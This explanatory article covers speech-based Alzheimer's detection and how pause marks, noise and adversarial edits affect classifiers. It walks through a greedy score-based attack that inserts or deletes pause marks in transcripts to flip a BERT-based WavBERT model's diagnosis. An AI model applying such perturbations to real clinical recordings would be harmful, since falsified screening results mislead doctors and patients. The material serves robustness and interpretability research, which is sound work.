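# How small changes to a recording affect speech-based Alzheimer's detection

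## How does software detect Alzheimer's disease from speech, and what counts as a small change?

Alzheimer's, the most common cause of dementia, is a brain disease that gradually weakens memory, thinking and language. Doctors diagnose it with cognitive tests, interviews, brain scans and, increasingly, blood tests, but many patients wait years for a diagnosis or never get one. Speech offers a cheaper way to look for signs of the disease. *Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias From Spontaneous Speech* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) lists trouble naming things, repetition, vague words and more frequent hesitation among the common signs.

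An Alzheimer's classifier is a program that labels a recording, or its transcript, as coming from a person with Alzheimer's disease or from a healthy person. The better classifiers label more than 80% of benchmark recordings correctly, but a change as small as one extra pause mark in a transcript can switch the label.

### From a picture to a label

An examiner usually records a person describing the Cookie Theft picture, a drawing from a standard language test called the Boston Diagnostic Aphasia Examination. It shows a kitchen where a boy on a tipping stool reaches for the cookie jar while his mother washes dishes and the sink overflows. TalkBank's *DementiaBank Protocol* sets out this task. In the largest commonly used collection, descriptions last 70 seconds on average and range from 18 seconds to nearly four and a half minutes, according to *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (Sun,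 Suresh Chandra and colleagues, 2026).

The software then prepares the file. The system that Li and colleagues built reduces the audio from 48,000 samples per second to 16,000, evens out the volume, trims the silence at both ends and suppresses background noise. Designs differ after this step, but every classifier uses some mix of the words, their timing and the sound of the voice. It combines these into one score, such as a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means that Alzheimer's is more likely. A threshold turns the score into a label. With a threshold of 0.50, recordings that score 0.52 and 0.97 both get the label "Alzheimer's", so a doctor who receives only the label cannot tell them apart.

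### Three ways to build the classifier

Some classifiers work on a transcript, typed by a person or produced by an automatic speech recognition (ASR) program. A language model such as BERT, which Google trained on large amounts of text, converts the words into a long list of numbers, and a small classifier turns that list into a score. A plain transcript loses the timing of the speech, so some researchers use punctuation to mark pauses instead of grammar. Zhu, Tran and colleagues (2021) used one such system, WavBERT, in *Towards Interpretability of Speech Pause in Dementia Detection using Adversarial Learning*. WavBERT estimates the length of each pause from the ASR output, then inserts a comma for a short pause and a full stop for a long one. Zhu and colleagues added a semicolon for the pauses in between. Li and colleagues used a similar code, with a comma for pauses under half a second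 and an ellipsis for those over two seconds.

Classifiers that use hand-built acoustic features ignore the words and rely on measurements of the voice that engineers chose in advance. In *Alzheimer's Dementia Recognition through Spontaneous Speech*, Luz, Haider and colleagues (2020) tried several sets of features. One contained 88 measurements of properties such as pitch, loudness and vocal irregularity, and another contained 6,373. A third had 13, all describing how much the person spoke, how fast, and with what pauses. The team cut each recording into stretches of speech, about 25 per person, and had the classifier label each one. They then gave the person the label that most of the stretches received.

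Self-supervised speech models don't need the list of measurements. Companies trained these networks, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, on large amounts of unlabelled speech, mostly from people with no known illness. In *Beyond Decodability*, Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) ran each recording through such a network and averaged the network's internal activity over time into one set of numbers. They then trained a simple linear classifier on these numbers, which labelled a recording as Alzheimer's if its score was positive. Because the network takes in raw sound, the numbers carry traces of everything in the file, including the effects of the room and the microphone.

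A newer method is to ask a general audio-language model whether the speaker shows signs of dementia. Sun and colleagues tried five such models without further training, and most could not reliably tell healthy speakers from ill ones. Qwen2-Audio labelled almost everyone healthy, and Audio Flamingo 3 labelled almost everyone ill.

### The recordings behind the accuracy figures

Nearly all of this work in English draws on one collection, the Pitt corpus. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh recorded it between 1983 and 1988, according to *Beyond surface form* (2025). TalkBank, which distributes the corpus, lists 104 controls, 208 people with dementia and 85 people with an unknown diagnosis. Participants came back yearly, so the same person can appear in several recordings.

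That makes accuracy hard to measure, because a classifier can score well by recognising a returning speaker. Differences in age or sex between the groups can also inflate the score. Luz and colleagues therefore drew two benchmark sets from the corpus, matched for age and sex, and invited other teams to compete on them. ADReSS appeared in 2020 and ADReSSo in 2021. ADReSS comes with manual transcripts and ADReSSo with audio only, according to *LSEAD* (2026), a paper on a newer screening system.

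| Set | Recordings | Alzheimer's / control | Training / test | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt corpus, Cookie Theft task | 552 | 309 / 243 | no official split | audio and transcripts |
| ADReSS | 156 | 78 / 78 | 108 / 48 | audio and manual transcripts |
| ADReSSo | 237 | 122 / 115 | 166 / 71 | audio only |

When the two groups are about equal in size, guessing gets about half the labels right. On the ADReSS test recordings, the organisers' reference classifiers reached 62.5% accuracy from acoustic features and 75% from manual transcripts. Two of the best competing systems, which also used the manual transcripts, reached 85.45% and 89.6%. For ADReSSo, *Detecting cognitive decline using speech only* (Luz, Haider and colleagues, 2021) reported 64.79% from acoustic features, 77.46% from automatic transcripts despite their many errors, and 78.87% from the two together. WavBERT later averaged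 82–83% on ADReSSo.

Kopar and colleagues report a different kind of figure for their HuBERT classifier, a balanced accuracy of 87%, which is the average of the share of patients and the share of controls that the classifier labels correctly. They calculated it by cross-validation on the 166 training recordings, repeatedly training on most of the set and scoring the rest. Others rely on cross-validation because, according to *Impact of automatic speech recognition quality on Alzheimer's disease detection* (2026), the organisers do not release the ADReSSo test labels for local scoring.

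The people in the benchmarks are also easier to classify than those at a memory clinic would be. On the Mini-Mental State Examination, a short cognitive test with a maximum of 30 points, patients in the ADReSSo training set average 17.4 and controls 29.0. Few people in the set are borderline cases, where a doctor would most want help.

In May 2026, Li and colleagues reported results on a harder task, which included a third group, people with mild cognitive impairment. They compared 18 speech and language models on 1,189 recordings of at most 30 seconds each. The best model used the internal representations of Whisper-medium, an OpenAI speech recogniser, and got 73.1% right. The best text model, BERT with pause marks, got 66.2%. Labelling every speaker healthy would have scored 59%. The 73% is not directly comparable with the high eighties reported for two classes, because three classes are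 harder to tell apart and the clips are shorter. Even with two classes, detection is hard on recordings from a new collection. When Sun and colleagues tested their main model on 56 such recordings, its best macro-F1 on the unprocessed audio was 0.74, where 1 is perfect for both groups.

### Why a score of 0.52 is fragile

If the score of the earlier recording drops by 0.03, from 0.52 to 0.49, it falls below the threshold and the label switches to "healthy", although nothing about the patient has changed. A recording that scored 0.97 would keep its label after the same drop.

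A linear classifier like the one Kopar and colleagues used computes z = w·h + b, where h is the list of numbers from the speech network, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The label depends on whether z is positive. The logistic function, the usual way to convert z to a probability, gives 0.52 when z is 0.08.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that h has 768 entries, that every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and that each entry shifts by 0.003 in the direction that lowers the score. Together the shifts lower z by 768 × 0.05 × 0.003, or about 0.115. That takes z from 0.08 to −0.035 and the probability to 0.49. If the same shifts went in random directions, they would mostly cancel out, and z would typically move by about 0.004, which is too little to change the label.

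A calculated change can therefore do more damage than a much larger accidental one. In practice an attacker alters the sound, not h itself, so the attacker has to find a change to the waveform that shifts h the right way once the network has processed it. The network can also magnify the change, so a recording can be at risk even if it doesn't start close to the threshold. Small edits to a transcript can matter too. A reader may barely notice an extra full stop, but BERT computes each word's representation from the surrounding text, including punctuation, so one mark can alter many of the numbers at once.

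### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that someone chooses, by search or calculation, to make a model answer wrongly. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls the altered input an adversarial example, and the use of one against a finished model an evasion attack. Amiri and Kodrasi (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Automatic Pathological Speech Detection Approaches*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

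max L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the recording, δ the added noise, f the classifier and y the true label. L measures how wrong the output is. The attacker looks for the δ that makes L as large as possible while keeping the size of δ under a limit ε. Without the limit, the attacker could defeat the classifier simply by drowning out the speech.

An attacker's search method depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the model's internals to calculate whether to raise or lower each sample of the waveform. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit recordings and see the output. NIST distinguishes black-box attacks that use the model's scores from those that use only its final label, and notes that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The pause attack by Zhu and colleagues uses only scores, but it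 also requires the ability to edit the transcript inside the system, which an ordinary user would not have.

Attack strength is the size of the permitted change. Researchers measure changes to pauses by the number of edits, and usually measure noise by the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is how much stronger the speech is than the noise, in decibels. A higher SNR means fainter noise. The speech has ten times the amplitude of the noise at 20 dB and a thousand times at 60 dB.

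Researchers measure the effect of an alteration in two ways. The first is to compare clean accuracy, the share of unaltered recordings labeled correctly, with accuracy under attack, the share labeled correctly after alteration. WavBERT's clean accuracy was 82–83%, and Zhu and colleagues measured 70–72% after one edit to the pause marks in each transcript. The second is the flip rate, the share of recordings whose label changes after an alteration, whether or not the original label was correct.

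Accuracy can fall only slightly even when many labels change. If software labels 85 of 100 recordings correctly, and background noise then changes ten labels from right to wrong and six from wrong to right, accuracy falls only from 85% to 81%, although 16% of the labels have changed. A deliberate attack corrects few labels by accident, because the attacker pushes every recording away from its true label.

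### Pauses, computed noise and ordinary noise

Researchers have tested three kinds of change, and a result for one is weak evidence about the others. A pause edit adds, deletes, lengthens or shortens one pause, either in the audio or in the marks that stand for pauses in a transcript. Zhu and colleagues edited only the marks, so their figures show how a transcript classifier responds to a different comma or full stop. Whether a real silence of the same length would produce the same mark depends on the speech recogniser.

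Computed noise is an adversarial perturbation of the waveform, faint enough that a listener should not notice it. The main study here, by Amiri and Kodrasi, used Spanish recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 healthy speakers. One of the two classifiers they attacked feeds the output of wav2vec 2.0 into a small network, the same basic design as many Alzheimer's classifiers. The result is therefore relevant to Alzheimer's detection, but the study did not test Alzheimer's speech, and Parkinson's disease changes the voice in other ways.

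Ordinary noise and echo come from fans, traffic and bare walls rather than from an attempt to fool a classifier, and people can hear them. *Overview of Automatic Speech Analysis and Technologies for Neurodegenerative Disorders* (2025) reports that, up to early 2025, only a few small studies had tried to make detectors of disordered speech robust to such conditions. Kopar and colleagues have since tested Alzheimer's classifiers on ADReSSo recordings with added noise at 20, 10, 5 and 0 dB, and with echo from real and simulated rooms. Even the quietest added noise, at 20 dB, has a hundred times the amplitude of the 60 dB perturbations in the Parkinson's study.

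## Why do pauses matter so much to these classifiers?

Alzheimer's disease slows several of the steps involved in speaking, which often causes pauses. To describe the Cookie Theft picture, for example, a person has to notice the stool, find the word "stool", plan a sentence and remember the plan while talking. Li and colleagues attribute patients' pauses to problems with word finding, working memory and planning, which decline early in dementia. Speakers with less spare mental capacity may also pause to gain time when a task gets harder. *Utilising speech-derived biomarkers to detect Alzheimer's disease with BERT-based language models* (Khanna, Ho and colleagues, 2026) also lists generally slower processing as a cause. Li and colleagues also cite research linking longer and more frequent pauses to tau, a protein that builds up in patients' brains.

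Healthy people also pause, but often in different places. Yuan, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Pauses for Detection of Alzheimer's Disease*, note that speakers tend to pause between a complicated subject and its verb phrase, and to pause for longer when the rest of the sentence is complicated. A pause after "the boy on the stool" is therefore ordinary, but one between "is" and "reaching" is more suspicious. In the ADReSSo training set, Zhu and colleagues found long pauses between "is" and another verb only in patients' transcripts. Where patients typically pause may also change as the disease progresses. Braun, Bayerl and colleagues (2024), in *Infusing Acoustic Pause Context into Text-Based Dementia Assessment*, cite a study in which people with mild Alzheimer's paused more within clauses, especially before nouns, while those with moderate Alzheimer's paused more at the start of clauses.

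### How far patients and controls overlap

Khanna and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients' pauses were, on average, about 1.2 standard deviations longer than those of controls of the same age. For people with mild cognitive impairment, the gap was 0.62. If each person's average pause length follows a bell curve that is equally wide in both groups, a gap of 1.2 means that the best single cut-off would classify about 73% of people correctly, and roughly one patient in nine would have shorter pauses than the average control. Under the same assumption, the best cut-off for a gap of 0.62 would classify only 62% correctly.

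Individual pauses are even harder to tell apart. In *Integrating Pause Information with Word Embeddings in Language Models*, Pu and Zhang (2025) plotted the gaps between words in ADReSSo, and most were close to zero. The difference between the groups became visible when they enlarged the part of the plot above 0.8 seconds, where patients had more and longer pauses. They also cite a study that found the same lopsided distribution in both patients and controls, with many short pauses and a long tail.

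Studies disagree on whether patients have more long pauses. Yuan and colleagues found more pauses of every length among the patients in the ADReSS training set, with the greatest difference in long ones. Khanna and colleagues compared 243 patient transcripts with 243 control transcripts from the Pitt corpus and found no significant difference in the number of long pauses (p = 0.569). This result is hard to reconcile with their own remark that pauses over two seconds are nearly absent in healthy older adults. The two studies measured pauses differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Yuan and colleagues used software to time every silence of at least 50 milliseconds, whereas Khanna and colleagues counted the marks that transcribers had typed for silences of more than about 1.5 seconds.

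### How a pause reaches the model

The simplest method is to summarise all the pauses in a few numbers. *Alzheimer Disease Classification through ASR-based Transcriptions* (Gómez-Zaragozá, Wills and colleagues, 2023) used the number of pauses, their mean length, their total length and the speech rate. One small edit hardly changes these numbers. If one of a recording's 40 pauses grows from 0.48 to 0.52 seconds, the mean rises by a thousandth of a second.

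Numbers that summarize a recording's pauses leave out where each pause fell, and they may not work well on their own. In *Transcript-Free Lightweight Detection of Alzheimer's Disease from Spontaneous Speech*, Gholijani Farahani and Bastanfard (2026) calculated 13 such numbers for 176 Pitt recordings, including the longest pause and the share of pauses over one second. Patients' pauses were visibly longer as a group, but a classifier using only these numbers averaged an AUC of 0.432 on new speakers. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random patient higher than a random control, so guessing would get 0.5. The researchers suggest that errors in detecting silence and differences between individual speakers hid the group difference.

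Liu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Pause Extraction and Encode Strategy for Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, used the same silence detector but kept the order of voice and silence. They divided the sound into frames of 0.03 seconds and labelled each frame 1 for voice or 0 for silence. Classifiers using these sequences were more accurate than those using either of the two large sets of voice measurements that Luz and colleagues had tried. This fits the idea that where pauses fall matters, although the two teams also used different recordings and tests.

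Transcript classifiers can take a pause's position into account because each pause mark sits between two particular words. Yuan and colleagues first removed the ordinary punctuation, then matched the transcript to the audio to time the gaps. They ignored gaps under 0.05 seconds and marked pauses of up to 0.5 seconds with a comma, those of 0.5 to 2 seconds with a full stop, and longer ones with an ellipsis. Li and colleagues, Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues, and *Leveraging Prompt Learning and Pause Encoding for Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (2024) later adopted the same cut-offs.

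*WavBERT* (Zhu, Obyat and colleagues, 2021) gets its pause marks from the speech recogniser instead. The recogniser, wav2vec, processes the sound in short slices and outputs either a letter or a "blank", meaning no new letter, for each one. *WavBERT* counts the blanks between words. A long run becomes a full stop, a shorter run becomes a comma, and an even shorter one gets no mark. The team used BERT to set the threshold automatically rather than choosing a length in seconds. In wav2vec 2.0, a slice lasts about 0.02 seconds, so half a second of silence would give about 25 blanks. The count is only an indirect measure of silence, because a recogniser can also output blanks during a noise or a drawn-out sound.

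Pu and Zhang recorded the length of each word and of the pause after it in steps of 0.01 seconds, up to a maximum of 3 seconds, instead of using broad length classes. Their system turns each of the two lengths into 384 numbers, joins them into a list of 768, and adds that list to the 768 numbers BERT uses to represent the word. This makes the pause part of the word's representation, so the transcript needs no extra symbol.

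Self-supervised speech models receive pauses without anyone having to mark them. Balagopalan and Novikova (2021), in *Comparing Acoustic-based Approaches for Alzheimer's Disease Detection*, put whole ADReSSo recordings, including silences, through wav2vec 2.0 and gave the output to simple classifiers. The model divides a recording into 0.02-second slices, so a 70-second description yields about 3,500 slices, and an extra second of silence adds 50. If the system averages over all the slices, the added silence has a small direct effect on the result. It can also change the output for other slices, because the network uses the surrounding sound to compute each one.

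It is difficult to tell how much such a model depends on pauses. Li and colleagues looked for familiar voice measurements that could explain the most influential numbers inside Whisper-medium, their best model. For Alzheimer's, the strongest links were with age and an unsteady voice. For healthy speakers, one link was with more uniform lengths of unvoiced stretches, which include pauses. These are correlations, so they don't show what changing a single pause would do.

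### When 0.04 seconds matters more than 1.3

Suppose a speaker says "the boy is reaching for the cookie jar" and stops for 0.48 seconds after "is". Under Yuan and colleagues' published scheme, BERT receives "the boy is , reaching for the cookie jar". If the pause lasts 0.52 seconds, the comma becomes a full stop. The difference is 0.04 seconds, or two slices of wav2vec 2.0, so a small timing error in the software could also turn the comma into a full stop.

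Now suppose the pause grows from 0.6 to 1.9 seconds. A listener would easily notice the difference, but both lengths fall in the middle class, so BERT receives the same text and gives the same score, even though this change is more than 30 times as large as the first.

A different symbol changes the label only if it moves the score across the threshold. Whether it does depends on the surrounding words and on what the model learned in training. BERT first learned from ordinary text, where a full stop ends a sentence, and then had to learn the full stop's new meaning from as few as 108 speakers.

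With other cut-offs, the weak points fall at different pause lengths. Braun and colleagues compared the scheme by Yuan and colleagues with three others. The first has six classes, based on pauses in American public radio interviews. The second has three classes and comes from a study in which people told a story from pictures. The third uses the same minimum pause length as the second but gives every pause the same mark.

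| Scheme | Length classes, in seconds | 0.48 → 0.52 | 0.6 → 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.05–0.5, 0.5–2, over 2 | new symbol | same symbol |
| Radio interviews | 0.05–0.1, 0.1–0.3, 0.3–0.6, 0.6–1, 1–2, over 2 | same symbol | new symbol |
| Storytelling | 0.2–0.6, 0.6–1.5, over 1.5 | same symbol | new symbol |
| Position only | 0.2 and over | same symbol | same symbol |
| Pu and Zhang | steps of 0.01, up to 3 | 4 steps | 130 steps |

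Pu and Zhang's finer steps remove the large jump at half a second, but they don't guarantee a smooth response, because the model learns the numbers for each step from data and could learn rather different numbers for neighbouring steps.

### How much pauses add to accuracy

Marking pauses in a transcript usually makes a classifier somewhat more accurate. But the benchmark test sets are so small that a gain of several percentage points can come from classifying just three or four more people correctly.

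| Study and method | Test set | Without pauses | With pauses | Change in correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues, manual transcripts | ADReSS | 79.2% | 85.4% | +3 of 48 |
| Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues, automatic transcripts | ADReSS | 75.0% | 83.3% | +4 of 48 |
| Pu and Zhang, punctuation marks | ADReSS | 70.8% | 77.1% | +3 of 48 |
| Pu and Zhang, word and pause lengths | ADReSS | 70.8% | 81.2% | +5 of 48 |
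| Pu and Zhang, punctuation marks | ADReSSo | 80.3% | 74.6% | −4 of 71 |
| Pu and Zhang, word and pause lengths | ADReSSo | 80.3% | 83.1% | +2 of 71 |

Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues also tried ordinary punctuation, which made little difference, so the benefit probably came from the timing rather than the commas and full stops themselves. But Pu and Zhang found that Yuan and colleagues' punctuation scheme made BERT less accurate on ADReSSo.

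Chance in training can affect accuracy as much as the pauses do. Yuan and colleagues trained BERT with pause marks 50 times, changing only the random starting point, and its cross-validated accuracy ranged from 75% to 86%. Because of this variation, they combined many runs of ERNIE, a language model similar to BERT, trained with pause marks, and reached 89.6% accuracy on the ADReSS test set.

Two larger comparisons appeared in 2026. In one, Li and colleagues concluded that adding pause marks to transcripts makes text models perform as well as acoustic ones. They compared three text models, with and without the marks, against 15 acoustic models on a three-way classification task, using five random splits of the recordings. With pause marks, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 66.2% for BERT, from 61.2% to 64.8% for BioBERT and from 62.6% to 65.0% for BioClinicalBERT. BioBERT and BioClinicalBERT are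 versions of BERT with extra training on medical text.

In these figures, pauses account for only a small part of BERT's performance. BERT did better than six of the 15 speech models without pause marks and seven with them. Adding the marks raised its accuracy by half a percentage point, or about one recording in a test set of 238, and its accuracy with them varied by more than that between splits. The best speech model was almost seven points more accurate than BERT with pause marks.

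Khanna and colleagues compared speech markers more directly. They prepared five versions of the same 486 transcripts: one with no markers, one with long pauses, one with filler sounds and false starts, one with unintelligible words, and one with all three markers. They trained BERT and two smaller variants, ALBERT and DistilBERT, on each version with five-fold cross-validation. The version with pauses had the best average macro-F1, 0.833, compared with 0.806 for the version with no markers. Unintelligible words scored 0.809, all the markers together 0.804, and fillers and false starts 0.800.

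Pause markers ranked first or nearly first for every model, and their advantage over no markers was statistically significant (p = 0.006). That p-value is probably too low, because the team pooled scores from three similar models tested on the same people and didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The controls were about seven years younger than the patients on average, so some of what the models learned from pauses may reflect age.

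Since the two groups had similar numbers of long pauses, Khanna and colleagues infer that the models used the position of the pauses. They don't report testing this by moving the marks to random places and retraining. Braun and colleagues offer some independent support from a study of 205 German speakers. When they used BERT to distinguish mild cognitive impairment from Alzheimer's in picture descriptions, marking only the position of pauses raised the AUC from 0.718 to 0.795, more than any scheme that also marked length. Length can also matter, depending on the task. For telling healthy speakers from patients, marking position alone raised the AUC only from 0.844 to 0.847, while using Yuan and colleagues' length classes raised it to 0.882.

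### Why one study found no benefit

Soroski, da Cunha Vasco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Web-Based Automatic Transcription for Alzheimer Speech Data*, found that marking pauses in transcripts made no significant difference to classification. They recorded 72 patients from a Canadian memory clinic and 77 healthy volunteers. People corrected the automatic transcripts, then added "uh", "um" and a "[pause]" label for each silence of at least 0.25 seconds. On picture descriptions, the additions raised BERT's AUC from 0.686 to 0.691 and lowered that of logistic regression, a simple linear method, from 0.755 to 0.743. When participants described a pleasant memory, the changes were also small and went in both directions.

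The design explains much of this result. Three of the four classifiers worked from lists of features such as vocabulary and grammar, and for the two description tasks none of these features measured pauses directly. Soroski and colleagues offer this as one explanation. BERT did receive the labels, but they did not distinguish a 0.3-second hesitation from a four-second silence, and many of the shorter pauses would have been normal. Adding fillers at the same time may not have helped either, since they did poorly in Khanna and colleagues' comparison.

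The patients also differed, as only 44 of the 72 had Alzheimer's. The others had mild cognitive impairment or memory complaints, and their pauses were probably closer to those of healthy people. Soroski and colleagues add that older adults in general pause more, which weakens the link between pauses and disease.

The result is still a useful warning, because Soroski and colleagues repeated their cross-validation ten times and tested the differences for significance, whereas several of the gains in the table above come from a single small test set. *Multimodal deep learning for dementia classification using text and audio* also reports only occasional, marginal improvements from adding sound and word timings to text. On the current evidence, pauses help most when the system records both their position and approximate length, and even then the gain is often only a few percentage points.

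A classifier can depend heavily on pauses even if adding pause marks to its transcripts improves its accuracy only slightly. Words and pauses carry some of the same information, since a person who can't find a word may pause and then choose a vaguer one, so a model without pause marks can do almost as well by using the vague word. A model trained with the marks may still give them a large weight, and then a wrong mark can change its answer even when the words are the same. WavBERT, which lost accuracy after a single edit per transcript, may be an example.

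## What happens when pauses are added or deleted?

Zhu and colleagues tested how much WavBERT depends on pauses by editing the pause marks in its transcripts and recording how the scores changed. Their aim was to explain the classifier rather than make it fail. When a classifier identifies a dog in a picture, a person can check whether it is responding to the dog or to the grass behind it. People can't check a transcript the same way, because a dementia diagnosis comes from a long clinical assessment and not from any particular word or pause. Editing one mark at a time at least shows which marks the score depends on.

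The team trained three versions of WavBERT on the 166 ADReSSo training recordings. The one-mark version uses only full stops, the two-mark version adds commas, and the three-mark version adds semicolons. Because chance affects training, the team trained each version ten times, attacked every model on the 71 test recordings and averaged the results.

### How the search works

The attack starts from a test transcript and its true label, and proceeds as follows:

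1. Note the model's score for the true label. For a patient this is the output for "Alzheimer's", and for a healthy speaker it is the output for "healthy".
2. Make every version of the transcript that differs by a single pause mark. Where two neighbouring words have no mark between them, add one. Where they have a mark, delete it or replace it with a different one.
3. Run the model on all these versions and keep the one with the lowest score for the true label.
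4. Start again from that version. Stop after 20 rounds, or sooner if no edit lowers the score any further.

Suppose a healthy speaker's transcript contains "the mother is washing dishes", and the one-mark version gives the transcript a "healthy" score of 1.2 (all scores here are invented). Adding a full stop after "mother" might lower the score to 1.1, adding one after "is" might lower it to 0.4, and adding one after "dishes" might raise it to 1.3. The search keeps the full stop after "is" because it lowers the score most. In the next round, it looks for the most damaging change to "the mother is . washing dishes".

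Computer scientists call this a greedy search, because it takes the best step available each time and never goes back. This needs little compute. A 100-word transcript has 99 gaps between words, and the one-mark version allows one edit per gap, either adding a full stop or deleting the one already there. The two-mark version allows two edits per gap and the three-mark version three. Twenty rounds take at most about 6,000 runs of the model, whereas trying every set of 20 gaps would take more than 10²⁰, even with only one kind of mark. However, a greedy search can miss pairs of edits that do little separately but a lot together.

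Even in the first round, the search can miss an edit that would reverse the label. WavBERT has one output for each label and predicts the label with the higher output. The search ranks edits only by how much they lower the output for the true label, so it may reject an edit that lowers this output slightly less but raises the other output more. Choosing edits by the difference between the two outputs would reverse at least as many correct labels with one edit, so the published figures may understate the weakness.

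The attacker needs the model's scores but not its gradients, which white-box attacks use. The attack also requires the true label, but an attacker who only wants to change the model's answer can use that answer instead, since it matches the true label whenever the model is right. Access to the scores matters more, because most single edits don't change the label, and an attacker who saw only labels couldn't rank them.

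### What one edit does

After one edit, average accuracy fell from 82–83% to 70–72%, or about eight more mistakes per model on the 71 test recordings. The most damaging single edit that the search found therefore reversed about one in seven correct labels.

That fall is about as large as the gain from marking pauses, so a single hostile edit per transcript left WavBERT no more accurate than a version without pause marks. In the paper that introduced WavBERT, Zhu and colleagues reported 73.24% accuracy on the same test recordings with no pause marks, 83.10% with full stops, and 80.28% with full stops and commas. The comparison is rough because those figures come from pooling the outputs of ten models, while the attack figures average the accuracies of ten models.

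Pooling the models' predictions might offer some protection. In the attack study, a majority vote of the ten models reached 83–84% accuracy on unaltered transcripts. The team reported accuracy under attack only as an average over individual models, so it is unclear whether an edit that makes one model misclassify a transcript would do the same to most of the other nine.

Zhu and colleagues point out that people often pause for reasons unrelated to their cognition. A harmless hesitation in the wrong place might change a person's result, but the experiment can't show how often this would happen because the team reported no comparison with random edits. In the one-mark version, a 100-word transcript has 99 possible edits. If just one of those edits reverses the label in each vulnerable transcript, a random edit would reverse about 0.1% of correct labels. If half of them do, a random edit would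 reverse about 7%. Both cases are consistent with the published fall in accuracy, but the risk to ordinary patients would be very different.

### More edits and more kinds of mark

Accuracy kept falling as the search made more edits. The paper plots the later steps without giving the values in its text, but it describes the further loss as significant and the three-mark version as the least accurate after 20 steps. Twenty edits is no longer a small change, since it can alter a fifth of the gaps between words in a 100-word transcript.

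The researchers conclude that the three-mark version is more vulnerable because it relies more on pauses. But part of the extra damage may come from the larger number of edits made to it, whether or not the model gives pauses more weight. On patients' transcripts, the search made an average of only 7.2 edits in the one-mark version before it found none that lowered the score further, compared with 15.2 in the two-mark version and 17.0 in the three-mark version. On healthy speakers' transcripts, the averages were closer, at 17.7, 19.7 and 19.8.

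The extra marks don't seem worth including in a detector in either case. In the original WavBERT paper, using commas as well as full stops lowered accuracy by almost three points. The paper suggests that the model may have learned accidental patterns from a small training set. Each additional mark also gives an attacker another option in every gap.

### Which edits push the score which way

The table below groups the team's counts of the kinds of edit that the search chose first. "Lengthened" means a mark for a longer pause replaced one for a shorter pause, and "shortened" means the opposite. Each of the 36 healthy speakers and 35 patients in the test set appears ten times, once for each trained model.

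| Version | Direction of the change in score | Added | Deleted | Lengthened | Shortened | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | towards Alzheimer's | 357 | 3 | – | – | 360 |
| One mark | towards healthy | 90 | 242 | – | – | 332 |
| Two marks | towards Alzheimer's | 335 | 9 | 16 | 0 | 360 |
| Two marks | towards healthy | 72 | 237 | 5 | 36 | 350 |
| Three marks | towards Alzheimer's | 334 | 9 | 17 | 0 | 360 |
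| Three marks | towards healthy | 84 | 202 | 5 | 59 | 350 |

Most of these changes in confidence did not reverse a label. Each version received about 700 first edits, and accuracy fell by 10 to 13 points, which means only about 70 to 90 labels were reversed. The one-mark total is 332 rather than 350 because in 18 of the 350 attacks on patients' transcripts, no single edit lowered the "Alzheimer's" score.

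The search nearly always added a pause to make a healthy speaker look ill, and usually deleted one to make a patient look healthy. This pattern fits the medical observation that patients pause more.

The deletions are stronger evidence for this pattern than the additions. Most gaps between words have no mark, so most of the possible edits are additions. In a 100-word transcript with five full stops, a random edit would be an addition about 95% of the time. The 357 additions out of 360 are therefore not very surprising. The 242 deletions out of 332 are much more surprising, because deletions are a small minority of the possible edits.

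Some added pauses make a speaker look healthier. When the search's first edit was to add a comma, the aim was almost always to make a patient look healthier (34 times against 1 in the two-mark version, and 36 against 2 in the three-mark version). Short pauses are a normal part of fluent speech, and the models may have learned to treat them that way. Zhu and colleagues make this point about commas, but they write that added full stops in the one-mark version also mostly moved scores towards healthy. In their table, 90 of these additions moved scores towards healthy and 357 towards Alzheimer's.

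The effect of commas also weakened as the attack went on. After 20 steps in the two-mark version, the search had added 1,631 commas to patients' transcripts and 1,365 to healthy speakers' transcripts. By then it had used the most effective edits, and the same mark could raise or lower a score depending on the words around it.

Because replacements were rarer than additions and deletions, the researchers infer that a pause's position matters more than its length. Braun and colleagues' German results for mild impairment also suggest this, but the attack counts are weak evidence for it. A replacement is possible only where a mark already exists, so the search had few opportunities to make one. A fairer comparison includes only edits to existing marks. In the three-mark version, the first edit to a patient's transcript deleted a mark 202 times and shortened one 59 times. But deleting a full stop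 is also the most extreme way to shorten a pause, so a model sensitive only to length might well produce a similar result.

### Where the sensitive pauses are

To find out which positions mattered, the team listed the words on either side of each edit. Pauses between "is" and another verb stood out. In the two-mark version, the first edit fell between "is" and "drying" 13 times and between "is" and "running" 11 times. By the end of the attack, "mother is [pause] washing dishes" was the most common four-word context in both the two-mark and three-mark versions, with 37 edits in each.

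A likely reason is that, among the 166 training recordings, only patients' transcripts had a long pause there, so the model learned to treat a full stop after "is" as a sure sign of Alzheimer's. In a sample that small, such a pattern can arise by chance. Healthy people also sometimes pause after "is" to look for a verb, and a larger sample would probably include some who did.

The edit counts depend on how often people use a phrase as well as on how sensitive the model is to a pause within it. After 20 steps, the most common two-word contexts were "and [pause] the", "the [pause] sink" and "on [pause] the", which appear in almost any description of the Cookie Theft picture. The paper lists how many edits fell in each context but not what share of its occurrences the search edited. Even the "is" pattern is a small part of the attack, since the 24 edits before "drying" and "running" make up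 about 3% of the first edits in the two-mark version.

Some of the sensitive pauses involved the examiner, whose speech is included in ADReSSo recordings. By the fifth step, the search often placed edits in phrases such as "the picture [pause] tell me", which is part of the examiner's instructions. Another frequent context, "the picture [pause] well the", seems to be where the participant takes over from the examiner, so a pause mark there may reflect how quickly the participant started to answer. None of these contexts was among the most common at the first step, and the researchers consider them less important than the pauses after "is".

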